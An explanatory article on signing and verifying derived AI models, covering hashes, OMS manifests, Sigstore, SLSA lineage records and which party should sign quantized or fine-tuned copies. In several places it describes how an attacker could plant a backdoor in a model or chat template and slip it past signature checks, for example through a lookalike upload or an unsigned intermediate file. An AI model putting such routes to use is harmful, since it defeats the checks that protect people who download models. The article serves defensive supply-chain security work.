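# Signing and verifying quantized, converted, merged and fine-tuned AI models

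## What a model signature covers and why a derived model falls outside it

Model signing attaches a digital signature to a released machine-learning model so that anyone who downloads it can check who published the files and whether they have been altered since. The practice comes from code signing, which software makers use for programs and updates. Most of what a publisher releases is weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training produces and that determine what the model computes. Developers such as Meta and IBM put weights on model hubs, websites that store and distribute models (Hugging Face is the best known), and people who download them can't tell by looking whether they have the right numbers. When Google announced the first stable release of an open-source signing library, it warned that an attacker who reaches the files between training and use could make small changes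 to the weights, add a backdoor that only particular inputs trigger, or exploit the file format to run code on the user's machine.

Many people, however, never run the files that the developer published. A hobbyist with a laptop may want a version a third of the size, and a company may want one trained further on its own documents. In each case, somebody makes a new model (the derivative) from the published one (the parent). Even if the parent has a valid signature, the derivative does not inherit it, because the publisher signed only the parent's files.

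### Hashes, signatures and the file manifest

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short number of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, the usual choice in model signing, produces a 256-bit hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, while changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are practically proof that two files are identical. Different hashes prove that the files differ but don't show by how much, so a file with one corrected typo looks as far from the original as a file with entirely new contents. Most of the difficulty with derived models comes from this property.

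To create a digital signature, the signer computes it from the message and a private key, which stays secret. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Forging a signature that passes this check is infeasible without the private key.

A model signature usually has to cover several files: a few very large ones with the weights, a configuration file with the dimensions of the architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file is signed separately, someone could combine signed files that were never meant to work together, and every signature would still verify. If all the files are signed as one blob, a user who needs only part of the model must still fetch and check all of it. The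 usual solution is to sign a file manifest, which lists the model's files with the hash of each. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends this design, partly because a computer can hash many files in parallel and partly because users can check just the files that matter to them.

### Signing and verifying under OMS

The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification turns this design into a common format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that is separate from the model. It contains the list of files with their hashes, an optional section for annotations, and a signature over the entire manifest. Because the signature is separate, a publisher can sign a model in any file format without repackaging it.

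The reference software is model-signing, a Python package from Sigstore, an open-source project that builds signing tools. The code in *model_signing.signing* hashes the model, builds a payload from the resulting manifest, signs the payload, and writes the signature to disk.

Hashing is the slow step because the program has to read every byte. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the library computes one SHA-256 hash per file by default, but a signer can instead split large files into shards (1 GB by default) and list a hash for each shard. The library skips git's version-control files. The signer can exclude others too, and the documentation's example leaves out README.md, which on Hugging Face is the model card, the page that describes the model and its intended uses. The signature covers only the files on the list, so an excluded file can change without invalidating the signature.

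The library then places the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard layout for signed claims about software. It wraps the statement and its signature in an envelope with whatever a verifier needs, such as a certificate. Descriptions differ on the statement's subject. In the package's README, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the subjects are the individual files with their hashes. A later code contribution by puerco (2025) instead uses a single "root" digest that the library computes over the whole model. The difference hardly affects integrity, since changing any listed file breaks the match under either layout. It matters more to someone who is writing a record about a derivative and needs one short identifier for the parent.

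To verify a model, the library first checks the signature over the manifest to establish that the manifest is authentic. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the resulting manifest with the signed one. If the two differ, the overview page of Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation treats the model's integrity as compromised. Red Hat tested this process on IBM's two-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model. The signed model passed verification, but after the tester deleted config.json, verification failed with a signature mismatch, even though the weights were unchanged.

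Extra files seem to make verification fail, just as missing ones do. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of the Granite models, tells readers to make sure before they begin that no files have been added, removed or modified. The package's change log, Sigstore's *Releases*, records a new option for ignoring files in the folder that are not in the manifest, which would be unnecessary if the default check accepted them.

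A publisher can sign in several ways, and the choice determines what a verifier has to trust:

- With a bare key, there is only a key pair, and the user must obtain the right public key from somewhere reliable.
- With a certificate, a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation (or the organisation vouches for itself, in a self-signed certificate).
- With a Sigstore identity, the signer logs in through an account at a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the rest: a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the signature to that account and expires shortly afterwards, and a public log records the event, so that a company can notice if someone signs a model in its name.

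NVIDIA uses a certificate and IBM uses a Sigstore identity. Under any of these methods, the user has to tell the software whose signature to expect, because a stranger can easily produce a valid one. Sigstore provides default settings for hashing and signing but not for verification, on the grounds that no sensible default exists.

### Four ways to make a derivative

Conversion rewrites a model in another file format, usually from safetensors and often to GGUF. A safetensors file has a short header that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor (an array of weights), followed by the raw numbers. GGUF, the single-file format that llama.cpp and related programs use to run models on one's own machine, holds the weights, tokenizer and settings together. The conversion program renames and moves the tensors and writes a new header, so the new file has a different hash even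 if every weight keeps its value. The model still computes the same function, apart from small rounding differences between the programs that run it, as long as the new number type can represent the old values. Converting from bfloat16, a common 16-bit type, to 32-bit floats loses nothing, but converting to float16 can change the weights because float16 has a narrower range and the largest and smallest values may not fit.

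Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit format allows sixteen codes per weight, and a scale factor shared by a small group of weights converts the codes back into approximate values. This changes nearly all of the weight data and the function the model computes. The quantized model's outputs usually differ only slightly from the parent's, but on some inputs the difference is enough to change an answer. Nobody can recover the original weights from the quantized file alone, because many different weights round to the same code.

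Adapter merging starts from a parent and an adapter, a small set of added weights that somebody trained to adjust it. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind, the adapter for a weight matrix $W$ consists of two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and merging computes

$$W' = W + sBA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072 numbers, against almost 16.8 million in $W$, or about 0.8%. Once merged, those few numbers can alter every entry of $W$. The merged model computes what the parent and the adapter compute together, up to rounding, and that differs from what the parent computes alone. A user can also leave the adapter unmerged and load it beside the parent. In that case the parent's files keep their bytes and the parent's signature still verifies over them, while the adapter is a separate file that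 this signature does not cover.

Fine-tuning continues training the parent model on new data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it is meant to change the function the model computes. The configuration and tokenizer files often stay byte-for-byte identical, so their hashes still match the parent's manifest while those of the weight files do not. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, an OMS signature is valid only if all components match, so a partial match fails verification.

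The number of changed bytes is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A lossless conversion rewrites everything without affecting behaviour. Editing only the chat template, the text that frames a user's messages before the model reads them, may change behaviour considerably even though every weight stays the same. A hash cannot reflect this difference, and the guidance on signing does not account for it. The Coalition for Secure AI tells producers to generate a new signature for any model derived from an earlier one by retraining, fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or another technique that alters it.

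### A signed parent and a 4-bit copy

Suppose a publisher releases a model with eight billion parameters in bfloat16. At two bytes per weight that makes 16 GB, which the publisher divides over four safetensors files. The publisher signs the folder and uploads the files with the signature. Some days later a quantizer, meaning a person or organisation that produces and publishes quantized models, downloads the folder, converts it to GGUF, quantizes it to 4 bits, and uploads a single file of a little under 5 GB. A user downloads that file, fetches the publisher's signature as well, and runs the verifier. With invented and shortened hashes, the comparison looks like this:

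| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the user's disk |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3b1e… | file absent |
| tokenizer.json | a07c… | file absent |
| model-00001-of-00004.safetensors | 91d4… | file absent |
| model-00002-of-00004.safetensors | c65f… | file absent |
| model-00003-of-00004.safetensors | 0e28… | file absent |
| model-00004-of-00004.safetensors | 7fa3… | file absent |
| model-Q4.gguf | no entry | 5d92… |

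The publisher's signature on the manifest is valid, and nobody has tampered with the list. Verification fails because no row matches the derived model.

Now suppose a second person uploads a GGUF file under the same name. This person fine-tuned the parent on examples that plant a backdoor, then converted and quantized it with the same tool and settings. The result has the same tensors in the same number formats, and therefore the same size. It loads normally and answers ordinary questions about as well as the file without the backdoor. Its hash is also missing from the manifest, so the verifier returns the same failure.

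In terms of probability, the check fails with certainty if the file is honest and with certainty if it is malicious:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{honest}) = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{tampered}) = 1$$

A mismatch is equally likely whether a quantized upload is honest or malicious, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between the two. A user who thought before the check that one such upload in a thousand was malicious should still think so afterwards. People who work with quantized models are also likely to learn to ignore the message, because the documentation describes any mismatch as compromised integrity and every honest quantization produces one.

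Putting the GGUF file in the same folder as the publisher's original files and turning on the option to ignore unsigned files would make things worse. The check should then succeed, because all the listed files are present and intact, but it would skip the GGUF file, the only one the user means to run. Hashing individual tensors, which Sigstore mentions as a possible way to make later versions faster, would not help much. The hashes of frozen layers in a fine-tuned model could still match, but a quantized model would have almost no matches, because llama.cpp's tools rewrite even the small tensors that they do not quantize, usually as 32-bit floats.

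If the publisher had made the GGUF file and put it in the folder before signing, the manifest would list it and the check would work despite the different format. NVIDIA does something close to this in its NGC catalog, where it has signed every model it publishes since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* places signing at the end of the pipeline, after training, optimization and packaging. The model in its demonstration is, judging by its version name, a pruned network in the ONNX format. The signature covers the pruned file, so a user can verify it without the unpruned one. A derivative falls outside the signature when someone other than the signer makes it, or when anyone makes it after the signing.

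### Integrity, origin and faithfulness

The user in the example wants to know whether the GGUF file is really a 4-bit version of the publisher's model. This involves three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

Integrity is the claim that the bytes have not changed since somebody computed their hashes. A plain checksum is enough to establish it if the user got the checksum from a reliable place. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's NIM containers (packages for running models) check the checksums of downloaded files automatically, but verifying the signature is a separate procedure. Integrity does not cover what happened before the hashing, so if a publisher signs a backdoored model, the signature will still verify. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an insider who tampers with a model between the end of training and its publication, and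 therefore advises signing as early as possible. Google's account similarly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Origin is the claim that a particular party published these bytes. A signature adds this claim to what a checksum provides, and the claim is only as reliable as the link between the key and the party. The party that published a model may not have made it. In NVIDIA's instructions, for example, the user checks a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA released these files. The user's belief that the weights are Meta's rests on NVIDIA's reputation, which is a decent reason to believe it but not cryptographic proof.

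Faithfulness is the claim that a derivative is the actual output of the stated transformation on the stated inputs. For a GGUF file, this means that the stated tool, run with the stated settings on the stated parent model, produces that file. OMS verification does not test this. The manifest lists the files of one model, and verification checks whether those files have changed since they were signed. The format's maintainers do not appear to want it to do more. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a thread in the project's repository, ralphbean argues that information about how someone built a model belongs in separate signed statements, known as attestations, and that the OMS signature should stay as it is.

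The Coalition for Secure AI groups these claims a little differently. In an "integrity claim", a named party vouches that a given model has a given hash, which combines integrity and origin in one statement. In a "provenance claim", the party also states a process and its inputs, and so asserts faithfulness. The coalition acknowledges that such a claim is an assertion. The user decides whether to trust the identity behind it, and trusts that identity less if the claim turns out to be false. This is a problem for derived models, because a user with only the file and the signed claim has no obvious way to discover that the claim is false.

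Faithfulness neither implies the other two claims nor follows from them. An unsigned, anonymous upload may be, bit for bit, the correct 4-bit version of the signed parent, and anyone able to repeat the quantization exactly could confirm it without knowing who the uploader was. The person with the backdoored file can also sign it under their own name. The check that failed before would then succeed, and the user would know who published the file and that nobody had changed it since, but would know no more than before about whether it came from the signed parent.

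## Who signs the derived model

Anyone who has a derivative's files can sign them, because the signing software does not check whether the signer made the model or has any connection with its parent. A valid signature on a GGUF file could come from the parent's developer, a hobbyist who quantized the model, the hub that stores the file, or the company about to run it. These signers know different things about the file, and each signature requires the user to trust different people and machines.

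### The claimant model

The Coalition for Secure AI bases its advice on a "claimant model", in which producers sign claims about a model and each user decides whose claims to believe. The coalition prefers this to a strong formal system because users set their own policies and can react quickly when something goes wrong.

There are three kinds of claim: integrity, provenance and property. For the 4-bit GGUF file in the earlier example, the quantizer's integrity claim would give the hash 5d92…, and a provenance claim would add the quantization tool, its settings and the signed parent. A property claim covers anything else about the model, such as its benchmark score.

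Property claims are often the easiest for an outsider to test. In *Antares-1B GGUF*, mattjoyce offers nine quantized versions of a small security model that searches code for vulnerable files. He ran each version on the model's own 499-task benchmark before publishing, and gives each file's SHA-256 hash. An outsider can check the scores by repeating the benchmark, without knowing how he made the files. But a model could score well on all 499 tasks and still have a backdoor that none of them triggers, so a true property claim doesn't make up for a missing provenance claim.

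The coalition assigns the duty to sign according to what a party does. Every producer of a derivative must sign it. A company that only downloads and runs a model is a consumer, but once it fine-tunes or quantizes the model it is also a producer. It should then verify the model it received and sign the one it made, and it can include the information it verified in its own attestations. A hub is normally a distributor, but it can also convert a model to a new format, make its own claims, or check others' claims. Any other party may add claims as separate attestations.

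The claimant model's weak point is that the only penalty for a false claim is a loss of trust. This penalty works only if somebody discovers the false claim and the author can't easily get a new identity. IBM could not abandon its name after signing a backdoored model, but the owner of an anonymous account can register another one the same day. An organisation can avoid this problem by accepting signatures only from a short list of identities, but this excludes most independent quantizers, including the careful ones.

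### Four possible signers

| Signer | What the signature asserts | What a verifier must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | "We released this version of our model" | The developer's key and its conversion pipeline | Making and testing every format |
| Independent quantizer or fine-tuner | "I published this file", and perhaps "I made it from that parent" | That person's honesty, skill and computer | Small for the signer; the verifier has to find out who the signer is |
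| Model hub | "This account uploaded these bytes", or "we made this file" | The hub's account security, or its build machines | Small for recording uploads; computing time and responsibility for building |
| Deploying organisation | "We approved this file for our own use" | The organisation's review process | Reviewing or making every file it runs |

Signing a model takes little work. OpenSSF provides one command to sign a model and another to verify it, and an organisation can keep its existing key management. With Sigstore, the signer has no long-lived key to protect. Provenance claims take more work. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software. In that study, the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication.

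### When the developer makes the derivative

Users need the least additional trust when the original developer signs the derived model, because they already trust that developer for the parent model. They still have to trust the developer's conversion pipeline, but they don't have to trust another party.

IBM has such a pipeline for its Granite models. According to IBM's *gguf*, the pipeline takes a model from IBM's Hugging Face account, converts it to GGUF, quantizes it, tests it and uploads the result. IBM lists 15 output formats for its language models, from 16-bit down to 2-bit. But it converts only some of its models, mainly those supported by a partner's software or used in a public tutorial or demonstration. Users who want another model or format must find an independent quantizer or do the work themselves.

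IBM clearly signs the original models. The file list in its *granite-4.1-8b* includes an 11.1 kB signature file, model.sig, next to four safetensors files. It is less clear whether IBM signs the GGUF files. When IBM launched Granite 4.0, it announced that it was signing all 4.0 checkpoints available on Hugging Face, which, read literally, includes the GGUF versions. But its detailed description of the pipeline covers conversion, testing and upload, with no signing step. IBM's verification guide, which calls model signing experimental, doesn't mention GGUF. The model card for an 8-bit version in IBM's *Granite Quantized Models* refers readers to the original model's card and doesn't mention a signature either. IBM most likely leaves the quantized files unsigned, although these documents don't rule out a signature added by some other route.

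IBM's upload script can include the automated workflow's name and run number in the unsigned message that accompanies each upload. Examples appear in *granite-3.0-1b-a400m-instruct-GGUF*, an early set of test files under mrutkows's personal account. These messages help readers find the run that produced a file, but anyone who can upload to a repository can type the same text. A Sigstore certificate can name an automated workload instead of a person, so the pipeline could sign under its own identity. A forger would then have to take over the workflow.

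This gap weakens one benefit the coalition claims for signing. It argues that if producer B signs all its models, nobody else can release a model and pass it off as B's. The argument works only if users know that B signs everything. As long as IBM may be publishing GGUF files without signatures, a missing signature on a supposed IBM GGUF file is not evidence that the file is fake.

NVIDIA's policy of signing everything it publishes in its NGC catalog is easier to apply. NVIDIA doesn't mention quantized variants by name, but a quantized model that it publishes there as a version should be covered, like the pruned model in its demonstration. Users can check directly, because the catalog puts a "Signed" badge on a model's details and version history pages, and NVIDIA's command-line tool has a column for it. The policy doesn't cover a 4-bit copy that somebody else makes from an NVIDIA model and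 uploads to another site.

Developers who sign derivatives also have to decide what the signature should cover. IBM passes its GGUF files to Ollama, a program and registry for running models locally, and adds a prompt template, a system prompt and settings such as temperature. A signature on the GGUF file alone would not reveal changes to these additions. IBM also packs some models into container images for Docker Hub, and each image is a new artifact with its own hash.

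### Independent quantizers and fine-tuners

A signature leaves out most of what a verifier needs to know about an independent quantizer. The model card *granite 4.2 8b GGUF* names the IBM parent, gives the llama.cpp release (b10603), and states that the files use an importance matrix, a set of statistics that guides rounding. IBM lists an earlier release, b9850, for its own conversion of the same model. 4-bit files made honestly by these two sources will almost certainly have different hashes, so an IBM signature on IBM's file would not help a user check the other one.

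Some quantizers also make other changes. According to its model card, Unsloth's *granite 4.1 3b GGUF* includes Unsloth's fixes to the chat template. The fixes may well be an improvement, but they make the file more than a quantized copy of IBM's model. A user who looked only at Unsloth's signature, if there were one, could not tell that the template had changed.

A fine-tuner's signature covers a larger change than a quantizer's and requires more trust from the user. Users can expect a quantized model to behave much like its parent, but a fine-tuner changes the behaviour on purpose, and an outsider can seldom tell an intended change from a planted one. A model may also be derived in several steps. For example, IBM released granite-4.0-1b, Cisco's Foundation AI group fine-tuned it into Antares-1B, and mattjoyce quantized Antares-1B. By signing the result, mattjoyce could vouch for the quantization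 from his own knowledge, but for the earlier steps he depends on what IBM and Cisco have published.

### Hubs that build and hubs that accept uploads

Software distribution has long used two arrangements, in which signatures mean different things. As Nesbitt describes, the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora receive source code from a vetted group of packagers, build the programs on their own machines and sign the result. A valid signature shows that the distribution built the package from source that one of those packagers supplied. Registries for programming languages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, accept finished packages from anyone with an account. A registry's signature shows that the bytes match the upload. This protects users against a tampered mirror, but a thief who uploads a package with a stolen password or token gets the same signature as the real author.

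Model hubs mostly resemble the second group. The quantizer makes the file on a computer that the hub never sees, so the hub can attest from its own knowledge only which account uploaded which bytes, and when. That is still useful if the hub describes it accurately. An npm package version published with provenance has separate statements about the build, signed with a Sigstore certificate, and the publication, signed with the registry's key. PyPI's usual attestation covers only which publisher uploaded the file. A user who sees "attestation" on a model page would need to know whether it covers the build or only the upload.

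A hub could also work like Debian, verifying the parent's signature, quantizing the model on its own machines and signing the output. Users would then no longer need to trust a separate quantizer for each file. Quantization suits this arrangement fairly well because the main inputs are one model and a few settings. Some of the tools already exist. IBM's description of its pipeline lists gguf-my-repo, a web tool endorsed by Hugging Face that converts and quantizes models. The hub would have to pay for the computing and take responsibility for the results, and an attacker who got into its build machines could alter every model they produced. Fine-tuning fits less well because the hub would need the training data and far more computing time.

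The coalition expects hubs to check signatures between upload and download, and to reject suspicious models and any files the manifest doesn't list. Google (2025) likewise wants verification at upload, when someone selects the model for an application, and when someone uses it as the starting point for further training. The coalition says model signing completely eliminates the risk that a malicious or compromised hub alters a model, which is true for a file the producer signed, as long as the user checks the signature and knows whose to expect. If the hub has converted the file, the producer's signature no longer covers it, and the user has to trust the hub.

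### The organisation that runs the model

A company or public body can sign the files it has approved for its own use. The signature tells outsiders little unless they trust the organisation's review, but the organisation's servers can use it to refuse any file that hasn't been approved. The coalition advises consumers to verify a model as close as possible to the time of use, ideally just before loading it from disk into memory. With an internal signature, the organisation can review a model carefully once and rely on that review whenever one of its machines loads the model.

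The organisation can also make the derivative itself. It downloads the signed parent, verifies it, quantizes it and signs the result. It then has to trust only the parent's developer, the quantization tool and its own computers. For an eight-billion-parameter Granite model, this means downloading about 17.6 GB instead of a ready-made 4-bit file of about 5.5 GB. Quantization usually takes minutes on an ordinary server, though computing an importance matrix takes longer. This seems to me a modest amount of extra work for a company with a few models in production, but it may be too much for a hobbyist who tries a new model every evening on a laptop.

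Under the coalition's rule, this company is now a producer. If it doesn't share the file, only its own machines use the signature. If it gives the file to a customer or subsidiary, the recipient has to ask the same questions about the company that the company avoided asking about others by doing the work itself.

### Whether the child's signature should depend on the parent's

In a chain like the one from IBM through Cisco to mattjoyce, one could require that the last signature count only while the earlier ones are valid. The coalition describes three levels of maturity for model signing. The first protects single models, the second adds "signature chaining" to verifiably link a model to the models it depends on, and the third adds detailed attestations and automated policy. But the coalition warns that parents will often lack the attestations needed for a complete lineage, and asks organisations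 to keep partial verification possible in that case. That is hard if an unsigned parent invalidates everything below it.

Another reason to keep a derivative's signature independent of its parent's is that the parent can change in harmless ways. In the listing for granite-4.1-8b, the weights are about two months old, while the model card and the signature file are both about one month old. IBM's verification command excludes only git's own files, so the signature also covers the model card, and the dates are consistent with IBM signing the model again after editing the card. If derivatives depended on the parent's current signature, an edit like this could break verification for all of them even though no weights changed.

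There is a serious argument for making the signatures on quantized copies fail automatically when the parent model is withdrawn. If a developer withdraws a parent because it has a backdoor, the backdoor may have survived quantization, and many users of the 4-bit copies will never read the notice. Automatic failure would at least stop those users. However, they would get the same message as for a damaged download, which people who work with quantized models already have reason to ignore.

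It works better to verify each signature on its own and check the parent separately. The child's signature then shows who signed the child and that its bytes have not changed since. The user's policy can require more, for example that the child's producer names a parent, that the parent has a valid signature, and that its developer has not withdrawn it. Checking the parent's signature takes little data because the signature file already contains the list of hashes. A verifier can confirm that IBM signed the named parent by fetching 11 kB instead of 17.6 GB.

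Valid signatures on a parent model and a derived model don't prove that one came from the other. An attacker can sign a malicious file and name a famous, properly signed model as its parent. The derived model's producer claims the link, and in a longer chain every such claim has to be true. If a user gives each of three claims a 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 3%.

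### When the quantizer signs only the output

In the simplest proposal, the quantizer only signs the finished GGUF file. But the person who uploaded the backdoored copy can sign too, so a valid signature is as uninformative as the earlier failed check, at least when the user knows nothing about either signer. The signer's record can change the odds. Someone who has published hundreds of models under one name without trouble is more likely to be trustworthy than a new account, and the signature ties the new file to that record. But the record may be weak evidence, because hardly anyone tests quantized files for backdoors. A long history without complaints may mean that nobody looked, and a patient attacker can publish clean files for a year before uploading a backdoored one.

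A signature can mislead even when the quantizer is honest. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those files had no attestations. Investigators could later use this difference to tell the two batches apart, but a user who required a valid attestation would still have installed the first batch.

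Signing the output is still worthwhile because it stops a thief who has the quantizer's upload token but can't sign as the quantizer, exposes changes made by a hub or mirror, and leaves evidence of who released a bad file. It doesn't protect against alterations made before signing, whether by the quantizer or by someone who had broken into the quantizer's machine.

A quantizer who signs only the output makes no claim about the parent that a repeat run could contradict. One who also signs a statement of the parent's hash, the tool and the settings takes a greater risk, because anyone with the parent can repeat those steps and compare the results. If the results differ, the quantizer has to explain why, though the cause may be innocent, such as a different compiler or processor.

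## Writing a record that ties a derivative to its signed parent

A lineage record is a signed statement that contains the derivative's hash, the hashes of its parents and a description of the transformation between them. There is no agreed layout yet for quantized models' lineage records, but in-toto and SLSA, two formats used for software more generally, can hold almost everything the record needs.

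### In-toto statements and SLSA provenance

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* divides a claim into four fields. One gives the version of the layout. The subject lists the files that the claim concerns, each with its hash and an optional name. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. OMS signatures already use this layout. ralphbean points out that a model's signature, its build provenance and its bill of materials can all be in-toto statements with different predicates.

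Software matches a statement to a file by hash alone, so renaming a GGUF file doesn't affect the match. If the subject lists hashes from several algorithms, a match on any one of them is enough. This is a risk with the older SHA-1 algorithm, because an attacker can feasibly construct a harmless file and a harmful one with the same SHA-1 hash. A record listing both the SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes of the harmless file would then match both files. Verifiers can prevent this by accepting only SHA-256 or an equally strong algorithm.

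SLSA provenance is a predicate that describes how somebody built an artifact. Users can compare the description with what they expected, and other people can repeat the build. The inputs go in four places:

- buildType names the general procedure, ideally with a link to a public description.
- externalParameters holds the choices of whoever requested the build. SLSA treats these as untrusted, so the record must include them and the verifier must check them.
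- internalParameters holds values that the build service sets itself. They are optional, and the verifier doesn't have to check them because the user already trusts the service.
- resolvedDependencies lists the files that went into the build, with their hashes.

The builder.id field identifies whoever ran the build. In SLSA's example, the parameters give a GitHub repository and its main branch, and the dependency list gives the exact commit the branch pointed to. Separating the two also works for models, since the contents of a hub repository can change while its name stays the same.

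Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that these general-purpose fields could hold the importance matrix and the build environment. In their view, quantization needs a profile, which is a set of rules on top of SLSA that makes those entries mandatory and specifies their contents.

### A complete record for a 4-bit GGUF file

In the earlier example, a publisher signed a model of eight billion parameters, and a quantizer made model-Q4.gguf from it. A record that follows such a profile might look like this, again with invented and shortened hashes:

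| Entry | Place in the statement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | subject | model-Q4.gguf, 5d92… |
| Procedure | buildType | Convert to GGUF, then quantize with llama.cpp |
| Parent's name | externalParameters | example/model-8B, main branch |
| Parent's contents | resolvedDependencies | Commit e41f…; config.json 3b1e…; weight files 91d4…, c65f…, 0e28…, 7fa3… |
| Parent's signature | resolvedDependencies | model.sig, b83a… |
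| Tokenizer | resolvedDependencies | tokenizer.json, a07c… |
| Chat template | resolvedDependencies | template.jinja, d2c8…, from the quantizer |
| Recipe | externalParameters and resolvedDependencies | Q4_K_M; recipe.txt, e905… |
| Importance matrix | resolvedDependencies | imatrix.gguf, 1f6b… |
| Tool source | resolvedDependencies | llama.cpp, release and commit |
| Build environment | externalParameters | x86-64; compiler and version; floating-point contraction off |
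| Intermediate file | byproducts | model-BF16.gguf, 44c7… |
| Builder | builder.id | The quantizer's own workstation |
| Signer | Certificate in the envelope | The quantizer's account |

To identify the parent, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing one root hash over the whole model, so that documents such as SLSA attestations can refer to it by a single value. But any edit to a signed file changes the root hash, even an edit to the model card like the one IBM seems to have made. A list of separate file hashes is slightly longer but more reliable, because the weight hashes will still match the new manifest after the model card changes.

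The quantizer should also publish a copy of the parent's signature file. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to use separate repositories for different model weights, so the parent's signature is usually in another repository, whose publisher may replace or delete it. A copy works as well as the original because a signature depends only on its contents.

The recipe has two entries because a preset name such as Q4_K_M doesn't always determine the number format of every tensor. SLSA recommends moving settings from the parameters into an input file, which the verifier can check with one hash. Here recipe.txt would list the format of each tensor and the tool's options.

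The importance matrix needs its own hash even if the quantizer uploads it in the same signed folder. Liu and Tsai point out that the folder's signature covers the matrix but doesn't tie it to the GGUF file made with it. If the quantizer used no matrix, the record should contain the word "none". SLSA treats an empty field the same as a missing one, so either could mean that there was no matrix or that the quantizer didn't record it. Liu and Tsai faced this ambiguity when they examined popular GGUF files. They had to treat a file with no trace of a matrix as made without one, although llama.cpp's --hide-imatrix option removes the trace.

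A GGUF file contains the tokenizer and chat template, so the output hash covers both, but the record also lists them separately to show where each came from. In the example, the tokenizer's hash matches the one in the publisher's manifest. The manifest has no chat template, so the quantizer supplied it and the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. The template's origin matters because, according to Liu and Tsai, attackers can put a backdoor in a chat template without changing the weights.

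The build environment fits SLSA's scheme less well. The build tool in Docker's *SLSA definitions* records the machine's platform, for example linux/amd64, as an internal parameter. This works when a trusted service sets the value. Someone quantizing a model at home has no such service, and with many quantization formats a different compiler or processor can change the stored weights. The table therefore puts these settings under externalParameters, where they are required and a verifier should reject anything unexpected.

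A second hash that covers only the tensor data is useful because two legitimate runs can produce different files with identical weights. This can happen when llama.cpp uses an importance matrix, because it writes the matrix's local file path into the GGUF file, and that path can differ between runs. The second hash belongs in the record's byproducts rather than its subject. A file matches the subject if any one of the hashes there matches, so a tensor-only hash would let the record match a file with the right weights and a malicious chat template.

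### Following the chain from the file to the publisher

Before checking anything, the user has to decide whose signatures to accept and for what. The check itself then has six steps:

1. Verify the quantizer's signature on the GGUF file.
2. Verify the signature on the lineage record, and check that the procedure and parameters are acceptable.
3. Hash the file on disk and compare the result with the record's subject, 5d92….
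4. Look up the parent's hashes in the publisher's file manifest.
5. Verify the publisher's signature on that manifest.
6. Compare every signer with the policy.

In practice, the user should carry out the sixth step at each signature, not at the end. The Coalition for Secure AI tells consumers to authenticate the signer's identity before checking the model's integrity. In SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying artifacts, the first step is likewise to check whether the builder is on the user's list of trusted builders.

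The publisher's expected identity must come from the user's policy, not from the lineage record. Otherwise an attacker could create an account with a name close to the publisher's, use it to sign a malicious parent, and write a record in which every hash and signature is correct. The policy should also limit what each party may sign. SLSA requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so GitHub, for example, can sign for builds on GitHub Actions but not for builds on Google's service. Similarly, a model user might accept a quantizer's signature on lineage records but not on a parent.

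For a single GGUF file, the first step is partly redundant because the signed record already contains the file's hash, which is enough to establish integrity and origin. A separate OMS signature is still convenient because existing tools can check it.

A failure in this procedure doesn't prove malice, but it narrows down the cause more than a mismatch with the parent's manifest, which every honest quantization produces. If the third step fails, the download is damaged or the record belongs to another file. If the fourth fails, the quantizer started from something other than the signed model, or the publisher has since signed a different version.

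A hub could run these checks once, at upload, and display the result as a badge on the model's page. It would have to word the badge carefully, because "Quantized from model-8B, verified" suggests that somebody tested the quantization, when the hub would only have verified signatures and compared hashes.

### Parents without hashes and unsigned intermediate files

Suppose the record named the parent only as example/model-8B. The quantizer downloads the model on Monday. On Friday the publisher discovers a backdoor, replaces the weights and signs the new version. On Saturday a user looks up the name, finds a valid signature from the right publisher, and concludes that the parent is fine. But the signature covers the new weights, and the 4-bit file was made from the backdoored ones.

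If the record contained hashes, the user would see that Monday's weight files are missing from the new manifest. A commit identifier also pins one version of a repository, but a verifier still needs the file hashes because the publisher signed those.

A less obvious break occurs when the record starts at an intermediate file. Converting safetensors to a 4-bit GGUF file usually involves writing a 16-bit GGUF file first. A quantizer might record that 16-bit file, 44c7…, as the parent and 5d92… as the output. But 44c7… is not in the publisher's manifest, and no signed record connects it to the files that are. Somebody could fine-tune a backdoor into the model before writing the 16-bit file and then sign this record, and every entry would be true. A rebuilder who repeated the quantization would also get output that matches 5d92….

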